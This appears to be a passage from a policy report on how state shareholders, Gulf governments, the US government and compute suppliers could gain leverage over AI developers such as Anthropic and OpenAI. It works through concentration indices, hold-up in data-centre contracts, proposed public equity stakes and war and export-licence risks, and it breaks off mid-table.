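A company may avoid offending a backer that has asked for nothing because it fears what the backer might do, which is known as anticipatory compliance. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called the general pattern, in which people adjust their behaviour to the response they expect, the rule of anticipated reactions. The "soft power" in Amodei's 2025 memo would work the same way.

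Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a report on a government's surveillance of dissidents. Its managers think the report is worth $5 million in reputation and influence, but see a 2% chance that the government will retaliate. The developer deals with three companies the government controls.

| What the developer could lose | Cost of losing it | Expected loss at a 2% chance |
|---|---|---|
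| A customer's contract | $60m | $1.2m |
| A fund's next investment | $90m | $1.8m |
| Timely delivery of a data centre | $150m | $3m |
| All three | $300m | $6m |

None of the three expected losses alone outweighs the report's $5 million benefit, but together they come to $6 million, so managers who care only about money would drop the report. An outsider who reviewed the contracts separately would correctly conclude that no single contract was enough to silence the developer.

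The result depends on the three companies acting together. If the government could direct only the customer, the expected loss would be $1.2 million and the developer would publish. Real state-linked companies probably fall between these two cases. MGX, for instance, also has outside investors to satisfy.

Anticipatory compliance leaves little evidence because nobody makes a request or a threat. If a developer shelves a report, a draft and a few messages may survive, but managers can attribute the decision to legal risk, bad timing or other priorities. Emerson noted that power becomes visible only when one party makes a demand that the other would prefer to resist. So if a fund and a developer never clash, the fund may have no power over the developer, or so much that the developer never tests it.

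Interviews with staff might not settle the matter either. Emerson described a process he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its values so that compliance hurts less. Employees who at first avoid criticising a government because it hosts their data centre may come to believe that an AI company should not comment on foreign governments. They could then honestly tell a researcher that the data centre had not affected their views.

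The lack of evidence is also a problem for the critics. If both silence and awkward statements count as proof of influence, almost nothing could show that a developer is independent. It should count against the theory when a developer openly refuses a backer or criticises one at some loss to itself. A better test than silence alone is to compare how a developer treats a government that invests in it with how it treats a similar government that does not. If it criticises both equally, the investment probably made little difference.

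### The concentration index

A concentration index measures how far a company relies on a few sources for something it needs. To calculate it, take each supplier's share of the total, square it and add up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first supplier's share, written as a decimal, and n is the number of suppliers. A company with one supplier scores 1, and a company with n equal suppliers scores 1/n. Economists call this sum the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and competition authorities use it to judge mergers. Hirschman's 1945 book used the square root of the same sum to measure how concentrated a country's trade was.

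Suppose ten suppliers each provide 10% of a developer's compute. Each share squared is 0.01, and the ten squares add up to an index of 0.10. If one state controls four of the ten, those four count as a single supplier with a 40% share, and 0.40 squared is 0.16. The other six add 0.06, so the index rises to 0.22.

Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of suppliers with equal shares that would produce the same score. The developer appeared to have ten suppliers, but its compute is as concentrated as if it had about four and a half. The two calculations use the same contracts and differ only in that the second accounts for who controls the suppliers. Regulators have different rules for deciding who controls a supplier.

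Combining two suppliers with shares a and b raises the index by 2ab, because (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab. The increase is 0.08 for two suppliers with 20% each, but only 0.0002 for two with 1% each. Grouping many tiny ties to one state therefore barely changes the index unless they add up to a large share.

OpenAI's $122 billion round in March 2026 can be used to test the critics' argument. The commitments from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank give a concentration index of about 0.29. If MGX had supplied all the rest, it would have added only about 0.01. The concentration came mainly from two American companies and a Japanese one, so an index of capital gives little support to the idea that OpenAI depended on Abu Dhabi for that round.

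A developer needs a separate index for each resource. If a state owns 5% of a developer's shares, provides 20% of its compute and accounts for 10% of its sales, adding the percentages to get 35% would be meaningless. This is a serious limitation because the critics are most concerned about a state with several kinds of tie. Estimating how much money the developer would lose, as in the surveillance report example, puts the ties on a common scale but requires guesses about how the state would behave.

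### Replacement time

The index does not account for how long it would take to replace a supplier. Suppose two developers each get 40% of their compute from one state and both score 0.22. One rents ordinary cloud servers and could move its work elsewhere in a month. The other uses purpose-built data centres and would need 18 months to find chips, buildings and power. If the state cut both off, the first would lose 0.4 months' worth of its total compute and the second 7.2 months' worth. The larger loss could be disastrous for a company that has to release competitive models several times a year.

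A party that accounts for a small share of a company's business can also pose a large risk if it can retaliate beyond the contract. The Pentagon contract at the centre of Anthropic's dispute in early 2026 was worth about $200 million, or roughly 1% of the company's annual revenue, according to Fortune. It would have added 0.0001 to a concentration index of Anthropic's customers. Two of Anthropic's investors, Lightspeed and Iconiq, still contacted other investors to look for a solution. The Defense Department's decision to label Anthropic a security risk could also affect what other customers did. A foreign government has similar powers over companies and property on its own territory.

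### How far the state depends on the developer

The index also leaves out what the state would lose if the relationship ended. Emerson defined one side's power advantage as its power over the other minus the other's power over it. A government that stopped supplying a developer might lose rent, the value of its shares and access to the developer's models. It would have to want the concession enough to accept those losses.

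Governments can come to depend heavily on the companies that supply their AI. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares today's sales of "sovereign" AI systems with the twentieth-century concessions that gave foreign companies exclusive rights to land in oil-producing countries. It argues that governments that buy these systems to gain independence may become vulnerable to the seller. ADNOC could face this problem if it built its production and trading systems around OpenAI's agents and then had to replace them.

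Abu Dhabi has limited that risk by investing in three developers through MGX, so a dispute with one would still leave it with ties to the other two. Emerson's theory implies that these alternatives reduce Abu Dhabi's dependence on each company and improve its bargaining position. Developers could respond by agreeing on a common policy towards Gulf investors. Emerson described such a coalition as a way for weaker parties to deny a stronger one its alternatives.

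The Gulf states depend much more on American technology as a whole, especially chips. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the UAE cut ties with the Chinese company Huawei to satisfy Microsoft, according to a German foreign-policy researcher interviewed by Computer Weekly. In September 2026 G42 was considering American ownership to protect its access to AI chips, according to a briefing that ran with The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Saudi Arabia had also lobbied repeatedly to come off the list of countries facing US chip restrictions, as the researcher Janet Egan told Fortune (2025). These cases suggest the Gulf states would hesitate to start a fight with an important American company.

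However, two parties who need each other equally can still have a great deal of influence over one another, as Emerson argued. OpenAI and Abu Dhabi might each avoid criticising the other for this reason, and an outside observer would see only a friendly partnership.

Much of the American leverage also belongs to the US government, and developers cannot use it at will. War on the Rocks describes chips and cloud access as tools Washington uses to align Gulf states with its security policy, and warns that this leverage is fragile without enforceable rules. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it temporarily withdrew the models worldwide, and governments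 and businesses in allied countries lost access without warning.

That episode showed how much other countries depend on American AI, but Washington made the decision, and Anthropic lost business because of it. A developer in a dispute with Abu Dhabi could threaten to withdraw its own models, but it would need the US government's help to threaten the emirate's chip supply. The government might value its relationship with Abu Dhabi more than helping the developer.

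## The case for accepting state shareholders

Some supporters of state investment accept that it makes developers more dependent but think it is worthwhile. They argue that governments can offer money, electricity and political support that developers cannot easily get elsewhere, and that putting conditions on these ties is better than refusing them. Some make this case for investment by allied foreign governments, mainly in the Gulf. Others make it for investment by the US government, which they think should own part of the AI industry so that the public shares in its gains.

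### Allied capital and energy

Data centres in allied countries could relieve pressure on the American power supply. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said at Davos in January 2026 that the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi could take on some of the energy burden as data centres pushed up American electricity use (The National, 2026). The relief would be modest, because even the full five-gigawatt campus, running at maximum power all year, would use about 44 terawatt-hours, roughly 1% of US electricity consumption.

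Sacks's larger argument, about China, was that the AI race will be won by the country whose chips and models the rest of the world uses. In March he called the decision to let the UAE buy advanced chips a turning point in making American technology a dominant standard (Combs, 2026, *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*). He also argued that refusing to sell the chips would drive the Gulf states towards China and its equipment maker Huawei (Fast Company, 2025).

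This argument has some logic because a choice of chips is hard to reverse. Engineers write software for a particular kind of chip, so a country that builds its first data centres around Nvidia's products has a reason to keep buying them. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, thinks the Gulf could become the world's third major centre of computing, after the United States and China. It argues that the Gulf's systems would be aligned with American companies, and so would help the United States outpace China's efforts to export its own AI to the Middle East, Africa and South Asia.

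China may not have been able to supply the Gulf with AI chips. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, argued that China could not make enough for itself, so every chip it sent to the UAE or Saudi Arabia would be one fewer at home. If so, Washington could have demanded stricter conditions without losing the Gulf's business. Sacks's argument will get stronger if Chinese factories produce enough chips to export.

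Critics also worry that American technology could reach China through the Gulf. In Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar says it's 'very important' to partner with Middle East*, Sacks agreed this was a serious concern but said the deals contained extensive security requirements.

The allied-capital argument mainly supports selling chips and building data centres abroad, although data centres are the tie that gives a foreign government the most leverage. It supports shareholdings much less, since the UAE could run its data centres on Nvidia chips without MGX owning any of Anthropic. Gulf capital helps developers pay for compute, but it does not commit the investor to American technology. Amodei took the opposite position in 2025, when he accepted Gulf money but opposed large training clusters in the Gulf.

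### The Gulf's search for American protection

Gulf governments also hope that AI will make them safer. If companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI come to rely on the Gulf, Washington should have more reason to defend it. Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called AI "the mother of all insurance policies", according to Semafor.

Semafor described the theory as untested. In 2025, Qatar obtained a non-binding security guarantee from the United States and Saudi Arabia secured a strategic defence agreement, but Semafor wrote that both arguably owed more to traditional diplomatic lobbying than to investment. It published this assessment days before the US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. The war may not settle the question, because the United States already had military bases in Qatar and the UAE and would have had reasons to defend them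 even without data centres.

The insurance theory is awkward for anyone who wants developers to accept Gulf money, because it implies that the Gulf states are seeking the same dependence that critics fear. The investment works as insurance only if losing the Gulf's capital or data centres would hurt the United States enough to change what Washington does. A government with that much influence over American defence policy could use it on other subjects too, such as human rights or chip exports.

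Developers could end up advancing a foreign government's interests in Washington. Suppose Congress considers restricting chip exports to a country where an American developer has spent $20 billion on data centres. The restriction would hurt both the developer and the foreign government, so the developer would have a reason to lobby against it even if the foreign government never asked it to.

One decision might fit this pattern, but it has other possible explanations. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) noted that President Trump rescinded the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, the Biden administration's detailed limits on chip exports, on the day he landed in Riyadh in May 2025. Companies would have had to start complying two days later, so the administration had a reason to act that week anyway. American chipmakers had also opposed the framework for their own reasons.

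### The case for a public stake at home

The argument for a US government stake starts from the prediction that if machines do more of the work, more of the income will go to their owners and wages will no longer spread the gains widely. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* used this reasoning to support OpenAI's idea of a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth. OpenAI proposed the fund in April 2026, in a set of ideas that its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) described as exploratory.

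Anthropic's listing showed how concentrated the gains can be. About 5,300 founders and employees held an estimated $433 billion, slightly more than the poorest 45 million American households combined, according to figures from investor Steven Rattner in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Team Now Worth More Than Bottom Third of All US Households*.

The government could tax these gains instead of owning shares. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that taxes on relevant companies, or a higher capital gains tax, could pay for long-term income support if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The main advantage of owning shares is that the government would benefit as soon as they rose in value. A developer's shares can rise by hundreds of billions of dollars while the company makes no profit and pays little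 corporation tax, and its founders pay no capital gains tax until they sell.

### Altman's offer of 5%

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has proposed giving the US government 5% of the company, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026). Under his proposal, other leading developers, such as Anthropic, Google and Meta, would give equal stakes to the same government vehicle. Altman first pitched the idea to the Trump administration in early 2025.

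The stake was worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's valuation in March 2026 and would be worth $62.5 billion at its November valuation. If the fund paid out 5% of the larger sum each year, each American would receive about $9. Equal stakes in the other companies would raise that figure, but none is known to have agreed.

Talks between OpenAI and the government were still conceptual in July, and a formal fund would probably need an act of Congress, according to Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* (2026), a commentary for large investors. The two had not announced an agreement by early December.

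### Sanders's public fund

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the AI industry. His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would impose a one-time tax, paid in newly issued shares, on companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, large AI models or advanced robotics. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund, halving every existing shareholder's percentage.

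The same tax would apply to later share issues, including shares for employees. A developer that sold a million new shares would have to give the fund another million shares for free, so raising capital from anyone would become more expensive.

Seven commissioners would run the fund and vote its shares. The president would choose them from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. The commissioners would elect as many directors to company boards as the fund's votes allowed. Those directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of other shareholders.

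Anthropic's share classes, which leave MGX with little say, would not stop this fund from gaining influence. The bill would give it half of each class, so it would apparently receive a second Class T share and a second Class F share. It would share the trust's power to choose four directors and the founders' power over most other votes, and it could block any proposal that needed a majority.

The bill might also force foreign state funds to sell their shares. It bars any entity engaged in another business from holding an AI company, but does not make clear whether that covers small shareholdings. A strict reading would exclude Amazon, Google and any sovereign fund that owns anything besides AI companies.

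Sanders's office put the fund's value at $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A 5% annual payout would be $350 billion, or just over $1,000 a person. But the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends. Shareholders who own the other half of the companies would receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies do not make a profit, according to Roll Call.

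The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee in June, and Roll Call wrote that it was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won control in November, but Sanders will have to reintroduce the bill after the current Congress ends in January 2027, and Trump could veto it.

### Trump's remarks on partnership

Trump likes the general idea but has not published a plan. Deutscher's *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he talked about giving "pieces" of AI companies to the public, which would become their partner. He expected to meet all the big developers the following week, but the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* found that nobody had scheduled such a meeting and that his remarks had surprised some of the companies.

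In a TIME interview published on 1 October, Trump ruled out nationalising the developers but said "I might" when asked about taking shares in them (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic and the administration had denied discussing a stake in the company.

Trump's model is the American chipmaker Intel. The US government agreed in August 2025 to invest $8.9 billion in the company for about 10% of its shares. The holding's value peaked at $61 billion, then fell to about $41 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*.

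By December 2026 the Trump administration had agreed or announced equity deals with 41 companies, according to the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank. Its *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* found that 22 of the deals had only been announced. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reported that Trump had also raised the idea of a stake in Nvidia, but said in November that he was concerned about legal problems, including insider trading.

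### When the owner is also the regulator

A government that owns part of an AI company makes money when the company grows. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculated that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give Washington a financial reason to help it. If regulators imposed a safety delay that cut the value of a $1 trillion developer by 10%, the government would lose $5 billion on a 5% stake and $50 billion on a 50% stake.

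Owning a stake in one company gives the government a reason to favour it over competitors. Supporters can reply that the government already has a financial interest in every profitable company through corporation tax, but tax revenue gives it little reason to prefer one company to another, since a competitor that takes the business will pay tax too. According to the Cato Institute, Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, asked who would win a Pentagon contract if the Pentagon owned shares in one supplier and a competitor offered a better price. Altman's plan for equal stakes would reduce favouritism among the leading developers, but the government would still have a reason to protect them from newcomers and from costly safety rules.

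Zuckerman (2026) suggested in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that developers may want a state shareholder as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. Payments to the public could add to this protection, because voters who receive them have a reason to want AI companies to stay profitable. Many people might oppose a safety law to protect a payment of $1,000 a year, though few would do so for $9.

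The government already has considerable power over developers, and a stake would probably add little to it. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in early 2026 without owning a share. With small stakes, the greater danger is that the government becomes too lenient toward developers.

Sanders's plan, by contrast, is meant to make developers less independent. He told reporters that the public needs the ability to say no to harmful developments. If the public should have that power, a developer's independence from an elected government is not always desirable. In September 2026, he and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would require federal approval before companies deploy advanced AI, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). If both bills passed, the government would decide whether to approve products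 from companies it half owned.

### Non-voting shares, arm's-length funds and dividend claims

Non-voting shares would stop a government from using its stake to choose directors or block decisions. It would still have an interest in a higher share price, and could still apply pressure in other ways. For example, Trump called for Intel's chief executive to resign days before announcing the government's investment in the company. That deal gave the government no board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

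An arm's-length fund would put the shares under managers whom ministers and regulators cannot direct. Under Sanders's bill, for example, no more than four commissioners could belong to one party, the president could remove them only for specific failings, and they would have to publish their votes every quarter. These rules would help only if the courts let Congress limit the president's power to remove officials, and the Trump administration has contested such limits.

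Norway's oil fund is the usual model for an arm's-length investor, but it also avoids the conflict between owning and regulating companies by investing only outside Norway, in companies regulated mainly by other countries. A US fund for American AI developers would own shares in companies that Washington regulates. Independent managers could stop officials from interfering in those companies, but the Treasury would still lose money if regulation reduced the value of the fund's shares.

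A dividend-only claim would give the government a share of a company's dividends, but no votes and no shares to sell. Officials would have less reason to worry about a fall in the share price, although the government would still gain from higher profits. But a company can reinvest its profits for years and pay no dividends. The claim would also work much like a tax on dividends, which Congress could impose on every company without the government owning part of any.

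These safeguards could apply to foreign funds too, but they would change little at Anthropic, where MGX already has few votes. They would not affect a foreign government's control over data centres on its territory.

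## How compute and purchase contracts give an investor leverage

A state-linked company that supplies a developer with data centres gains leverage over it gradually, through what economists call the hold-up problem. The developer signs a contract for computing capacity, often before the data centres are built. It then plans its next models around that capacity, sells services that will run on it and adapts its software to the chips in those data centres. If the two sides later have a dispute, or need to negotiate a renewal or more capacity, the developer has to bargain with a supplier it cannot quickly leave.

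Anthropic buys much of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). New American data-centre campuses can wait years for electricity, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). A developer can get some capacity sooner if it pays enough. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, at significantly higher prices than for comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. This spending was one of two main reasons the company went from an operating profit to a loss that quarter.

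Suppose a developer rents a Gulf data centre for $2 billion a year and the lease is about to end. Replacing it would take 18 months. In the meantime, the developer can find temporary capacity for half the work at a 50% premium, which costs an extra $750 million. It has to drop the other half, losing $3 billion of revenue but saving $1.5 billion in rent. Moving costs another $250 million. Leaving would therefore cost the developer $2.5 billion, so it would be better off accepting any demand that costs less. The landlord could ask for higher rent, or for something unrelated to the building, such as a model for the country's interior ministry.

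If the developer had arranged a replacement 18 months before the lease ended, leaving would have cost only the $250 million for the move. The landlord would also lose rent if the building stood empty. While compute is scarce, another tenant would probably take the space, but in a glut the landlord might struggle to fill it, which would give the developer the stronger position.

### The terms that decide who holds power

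A take-or-pay term makes the buyer pay for agreed capacity even if the capacity goes unused. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and pay any shortfall, according to Mint's *Explained*. If Anthropic moved that work to another supplier, it would have to pay both suppliers. In return, the developer gets a claim on capacity that competitors also want.

A long contract postpones the renewal, when the supplier's bargaining position is strongest, but commits the developer to today's price and equipment. A short contract lets either side replace the other sooner.

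Either Anthropic or SpaceX can end their computing agreement on 90 days' notice once its initial periods expire in early 2027. This notice period favours whichever side can replace the other faster. Anthropic could have three months to replace capacity that it would normally order 12 to 18 months ahead. The same clause would help Anthropic if prices fell or a better chip came out.

Priority access puts one customer ahead of others when capacity is short. Its value depends on the price and on whether the host government's needs come first. Exclusivity can help or harm a developer. A data centre that serves only one developer gives it secure capacity, as Amazon's Rainier campus does for Anthropic, but a promise to buy from only one supplier would remove the developer's alternatives.

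Step-in rights let a lender or customer take over a project when its operator fails. A developer with these rights could bring in a new operator if a data centre's owner went bankrupt. The rights would be much less useful in a dispute with the host government, because the new operator would still need visas, permits and electricity.

The governing law determines how a court or arbitrator reads the contract. International companies often choose English or New York law and send disputes to arbitrators in a neutral city. Arbitrators can award damages, but the developer may then have to collect them from a state-owned company that claims immunity from foreign courts. A developer that wins its case might still be paid years after it needed the compute.

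Anthropic's terms are public because it had to describe its main contracts before listing. The contracts behind Stargate UAE and the HUMAIN–xAI project are not public, so outsiders cannot tell which of these protections OpenAI and xAI have.

### Whom an offtake contract binds

An offtake contract mainly binds the buyer, because a developer that commits to buy computing capacity owes the money even if its own sales disappoint. The supplier can borrow against that commitment to build, but it then depends on the developer too, since it has to pay for construction and recover the cost over many years. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) also pointed out this risk.

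When a state company commits to buy a developer's AI services, it is the company that owes payment. Suppose a state oil company promises to spend $500 million a year for five years. If the developer criticises the company's government in the second year, the company cannot lawfully respond by stopping payment. But by the fifth year, the developer may have hired staff and bought compute to serve the company, which can then threaten not to renew. Without a minimum purchase, the company could threaten to stop buying as early as the first year.

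*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had not yet delivered. By the autumn, Anthropic's own purchase and lease commitments totalled $895.4 billion. The company has been offering business customers lower prices for signing multi-year contracts with fixed minimums.

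The best-documented state purchase is ADNOC's agreement with OpenAI and G42. ADNOC plans to use OpenAI's Frontier platform to coordinate work that separate teams now do with different software, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The price and any minimum purchase are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI would lose if ADNOC left.

ADNOC could probably do part of the work without OpenAI, at least early in the agreement. It already uses ENERGYai, a system it developed with the technology company AIQ, and has more than 200 AI applications in use or in development. Abu Dhabi's crown prince attended the signing and met Sam Altman, so OpenAI might reasonably expect a dispute with ADNOC to reach the emirate's rulers.

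### Data-centre deals with state-linked companies

Announcements usually give the capacity a site might eventually have. An investor can cut off only operating capacity today, although a developer may already have planned around buildings under construction. The table separates these stages for the main projects.

| Project | State-linked party | Announced | Financed or under construction | Operating |
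|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | G42 | 1 GW, on a campus planned for 5 GW | First phase under construction since 2025, at a planned cost of $30bn for 1 GW | None confirmed by late October 2026; first 200 MW due in 2026 |
| HUMAIN and xAI, Saudi Arabia | HUMAIN | More than 500 MW | Unknown | None confirmed |
| Aligned Data Centers, United States | MGX, with partners | Purchase for about $40bn, now complete | A further $5bn committed to expansion | Existing data centres; use by frontier developers unknown |
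| Campus AI, France | MGX and Bpifrance | Up to 3 GW | Unknown | None confirmed |

G42 is building Stargate UAE with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. In September 2026 it told Reuters that work was going to plan (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*). But The National wrote in late October that it was unclear how far the first phase had progressed, and that everything beyond it was still only planned. Even if the first 200 megawatts opened on time, OpenAI could lose access to only a fifth of the planned cluster, so most of Abu Dhabi's leverage as its landlord would come only with later phases.

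It could grow quickly because the state also controls the electricity. State-backed companies plan much of the UAE's generation, transmission and demand together, which lets them build faster than developers can in the United States. The country does not yet allow companies to buy power directly from a generator under a corporate power purchase agreement, so OpenAI could not switch to an independent power station if it fell out with the authorities.

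Expansion would give the authorities another chance to bargain. At full load, the first gigawatt would use almost three times as much electricity as all the UAE's data centres do today. The full five gigawatts would use as much as a quarter of the electricity the country now consumes. The UAE doesn't have that much power to spare, so each major expansion would need new generating capacity, and state companies would decide when to build it.

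Abu Dhabi agreed to cut AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States in return for the project, Nvidia chips and other American technology. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, MGX is one of four companies expected to share the $500 billion cost of the American programme. Although the UAE cannot switch off a data centre in Texas, MGX could decline to help fund further construction.

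xAI has less reason than most developers to fear losing its planned site in Saudi Arabia. Its parent company, SpaceX, owns so much computing capacity that it rents some to Anthropic, for about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is available. If HUMAIN withdrew, SpaceX could eventually end that agreement and give the capacity to xAI. It would lose the rent, but it would not have to wait for someone to build a new data centre.

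MGX's purchase of Aligned gives Abu Dhabi part of an operating business, but under very different conditions from Stargate UAE. Aligned's buildings are subject to American law, and MGX shares ownership with partners who want tenants. The main concerns for a frontier developer renting from Aligned would be renewals and access to new buildings. MGX's influence over those decisions would depend on its undisclosed rights under its agreement with the other owners. That influence matters more because the $5 billion for expansion will give the owners new space to allocate.

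At Campus AI in France, Mistral is both a partner in the venture and a customer with priority access, so it should have more say than an ordinary tenant. But Bpifrance is also a partner and a Mistral shareholder, so the French state would have a stake in both Mistral and its compute, on territory it governs. Dependence on France is probably a larger concern for Mistral than dependence on Abu Dhabi.

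### War damage and export licences

Iranian strikes in March 2026 damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Reuters reported that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that identified Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also been attacked. A former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned in October that data centres across the region could be targets if fighting resumed.

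Emirati officials have been revising the plan for the five-gigawatt campus. They will probably spread later phases across several sites, and they have considered underground buildings, missile and drone interceptors, and extra backup power and cooling. Using several sites would make it harder for one attack to disable everything. But every site needs its own grid connection, and large training runs work best when the chips are close together. A developer might end up with capacity that is safer but more expensive and less useful for training.

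War also weakens the protection a contract offers. Many contracts have a force majeure clause, which excuses a supplier from delivering when war makes delivery impossible. The developer would then lose the capacity without getting damages, and might still owe some payments if the contract was badly drafted. This risk may give OpenAI a reason to demand better terms, or to use the site for work it could move elsewhere, and it does not help the UAE bargain with OpenAI.

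A Gulf data centre also needs American permission to import advanced chips. The UAE's ambassador to Washington said that the first batch had reached the country by May 2026 and more shipments were on the way, but did not say how many chips had arrived, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). A developer that plans around this capacity therefore depends on Abu Dhabi for the site and power and on Washington for the chips.

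A contract would offer little protection if the US government stopped chip shipments. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, foreign customers had no contractual remedy when the government's licence order led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. OpenAI might be in a similar position if an export decision left G42 with a finished building but no chips.

### Anthropic's private suppliers

Anthropic's largest known compute contracts are with American companies that no foreign state controls. The figures in the table come from Tom's Hardware, except Google's total, which Anthropic raised in its November filing, according to Rijo.

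| Supplier | Amount | Period | How the contract can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (chip leases) | About $161.2bn, before interest | Five-year leases, starting as capacity arrives | Only if one side defaults |
| Google | About $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | Either side can give 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |
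| Amazon | At least $110bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | November 2026 to May 2033 | After a serious breach that Microsoft fails to fix, or for capacity it does not deliver |

SpaceX has the most immediate leverage. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing, or nearly $45 billion in total (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). By October, further agreements had raised the maximum total to $120.5 billion and the monthly payment to about $3.1 billion from December (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, 2026). That monthly payment is about two-thirds more than Anthropic's average monthly spending on all compute in the second quarter.

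Tom's Hardware estimated that the five contracts would cost about $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers had delivered everything. SpaceX would receive about $37 billion of that, or 36%. From spring 2027, Elon Musk, whose company makes a competing model, could withdraw capacity that accounts for over a third of the spending on Anthropic's biggest contracts. Anthropic's best protection is probably that SpaceX would lose about $37 billion a year unless it found another tenant.

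Gulf investors have an indirect interest in this contract. MGX owns shares in both SpaceX and Anthropic. According to Gulf News, its directors noted in October that SpaceX's revenue from leasing compute was growing faster. If SpaceX cut Anthropic off, MGX could lose money on both holdings. MGX could not order a cutoff, because Musk controls the votes at SpaceX.

Amazon and Google are less free to end their relationships with Anthropic, but they deal with it in more ways. Along with Microsoft, they sell it compute, resell its models and develop competing ones. Anthropic warned that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own, Reuters reported. Amazon and Google's shareholdings partly offset this. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, according to Mint, so it would hurt its own investment if it seriously damaged the company.

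Suppliers also finance Anthropic on a scale that no state fund is known to match. Broadcom could provide $42 billion, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026). The combined $77 billion is about 17 times the $4.5 billion that GIC has reportedly invested. Mint reported that Amazon will release its $15 billion in three parts as Anthropic meets targets for computing capacity. The contract therefore links Amazon's money to Anthropic's use of compute, and critics fear that a state investor might seek the same kind of link.

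The physical capacity is also much larger. Anthropic said in its Series H announcement, in the version GIC published, that it had agreed to take up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom. Each deal is as large as the entire campus planned in Abu Dhabi.

These comparisons show that Anthropic currently depends far more on private suppliers than on any Gulf state. But a gigawatt of data-centre capacity in Abu Dhabi could carry different risks from the same capacity in Virginia. Amazon usually wants to make money, and Anthropic could take it to an American court. A government might accept a financial loss to get a political concession, and it can change the laws that apply to the data centre.

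Anthropic has tried to depend less on any one supplier by writing software that spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. It has also begun a programme, Anthropic Direct, in which outside companies provide the land, power and data-centre operations while Anthropic leases the computing capacity itself. This reduces its reliance on cloud companies that sell competing models, but increases its reliance on data-centre landlords. State funds are buying into the data-centre business, as MGX did with Aligned.

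### Why the published totals differ

Published estimates of Anthropic's compute commitments range from about $450 billion to almost $900 billion. They differ mostly because they include different contracts, and partly because of new deals.

| Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About $450bn | Cloud contracts in a draft prospectus | Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi |
| At least $475bn | Cloud contracts in the October filing | Kahn |
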